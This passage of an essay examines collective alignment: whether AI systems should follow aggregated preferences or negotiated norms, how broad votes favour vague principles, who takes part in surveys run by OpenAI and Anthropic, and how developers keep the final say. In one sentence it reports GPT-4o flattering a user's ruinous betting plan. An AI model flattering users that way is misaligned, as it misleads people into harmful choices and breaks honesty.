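*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, a project from October 2026, separates two questions that such surveys usually combine. It asks participants which values they personally endorse and which they believe their community expects, even if they disagree. Ruth might think that nobody should promote betting but believe that most people around her see no harm in it. Developers need the first answer to build a chatbot that follows the rules people think are right, and the second to build one that respects local customs. People can be mistaken about their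 neighbours, so the second answer is only indirect evidence of what a community accepts.

### The case for norms over preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for a system that serves many people. People form preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. Preferences also change with the situation. Even a perfect total of everyone's preferences would not guarantee an acceptable result, because some preferences are objectionable. The researchers add that, in practice, developers confuse a rater's judgment that an answer meets a particular norm with the rater's overall preference for it.

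They conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, if an email provider's role is to deliver the mail people have asked for, Greta should get her newsletter, Ines has a legitimate complaint about the bookmaker, and Paul's reports should not affect what Greta receives. By the same argument, GPT-4o's flattery was wrong because a good assistant doesn't praise a ruinous betting plan, however many users enjoy the praise.

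A defender of preferences can reply that we can observe an agreement only through what people say and do. To find out which norms people accept, a developer has to ask them, count the answers and decide what to do about dissent. That requires an aggregation rule, which brings back the problems of voting. Paul's view that nobody should receive gambling promotions could also count as a preference about everybody's mail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem to accept part of this reply, since their alternatives include eliciting people's normative judgments.

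The reply is right that norms need evidence from people, but it does little to defend current practice. Even if a spam report and a vote on a rule both express preferences, a company that has collected only spam reports still has to guess how people would vote. In the experiment on dress codes and school meals, people's verdicts changed with the question, although the rule and the items stayed the same.

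Winning a count is also different from reaching an agreement. A large majority can outvote any objection, whereas people who are negotiating have to answer it or change the proposal. *What are human values* (2024) offers some evidence that people will accept a result they did not choose. Its 500 American participants said which values should guide a chatbot on three divisive subjects, including advice about abortion. Some 89 percent thought the outcome was fair, even if the group had not voted their own value the wisest. Participants may judge the process more kindly than people who didn't take part, but a count of preferences would not have measured their willingness to accept the result.

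The argument from social roles is weakest where people disagree about the role. Ruth wants her provider to protect her from betting promotions, and Omar thinks that is none of its business. Knowing that the provider's job is to deliver mail doesn't settle which of them is right.

### Agreement on vague principles

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in their Polis vote. The typical statement divided people about as much as an 87 to 13 split would. But almost everyone can agree that a chatbot should be respectful, even people who would disagree about whether a particular answer was respectful. Selecting the statements with the widest support therefore favours vague ones, and leaves the disagreement to be settled by whoever interprets them, which in Constitutional AI is a language model.

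OpenAI had the same difficulty with its own document. It notes that a phrase such as "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can produce quite different rankings depending on how a model interprets it. When participants wrote criteria for specific prompts, they revealed conflicts that a general principle would have hidden. A company could reduce the problem by asking people to vote on a principle and to say which answers break it. The second question would have to mention the principle, since asking only about an answer's features could produce a harsher rule than people intended.

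### Who takes part

None of these projects comes close to a negotiation among everyone affected. A representative sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate what a country thinks, but too small to show much about that country's minorities or about many countries at once. If a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had about 37 each on average. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) describes other projects, with between 44 participants, in one that worked closely with a community, and about 15,000 across five countries. The larger surveys can represent more people, but they leave less time for each person to explain a view or hear an objection.

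The sample may also leave out the people a rule affects most. Anthropic's participants had to know something about generative AI, and OpenAI's had to read English. More encouragingly, *What are human values* found that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without the researchers deciding in advance who counted as an expert. But this can only happen if the sample includes such people.

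### The developer's final say

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* objects that participants in such projects provide input but have no power over the final model. This applies to both companies' experiments. Anthropic's participants did not choose the cut-off or approve the rewording, and OpenAI's staff could reject any proposal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but this overstates the public's influence, since the company can set aside the survey's results.

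OpenAI may still have been right to refuse tailored political content. A voter might enjoy a message written just for her, but a campaign could use the same ability to manipulate millions of people. The survey showed participants one prompt at a time and did not ask them to weigh that risk. Their rankings were evidence of what they liked, so OpenAI could decline the proposal without overruling a norm they had expressed.

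But the proposals OpenAI adopted have the same weakness. If isolated rankings are too weak as evidence to justify a change the company thinks dangerous, they are also weak evidence for one it finds convenient. OpenAI could have gone back to the participants, explained the risks and asked whether ChatGPT should write such messages for anyone. It acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them.

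OpenAI published the survey data and said which proposals it had declined, so outsiders can at least dispute its decisions. A company could go further by promising to adopt any rule that passes a certain vote, with stated exceptions. OpenAI has made no such promise. It says public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so people have the least influence over the rules that ChatGPT's users cannot switch off.
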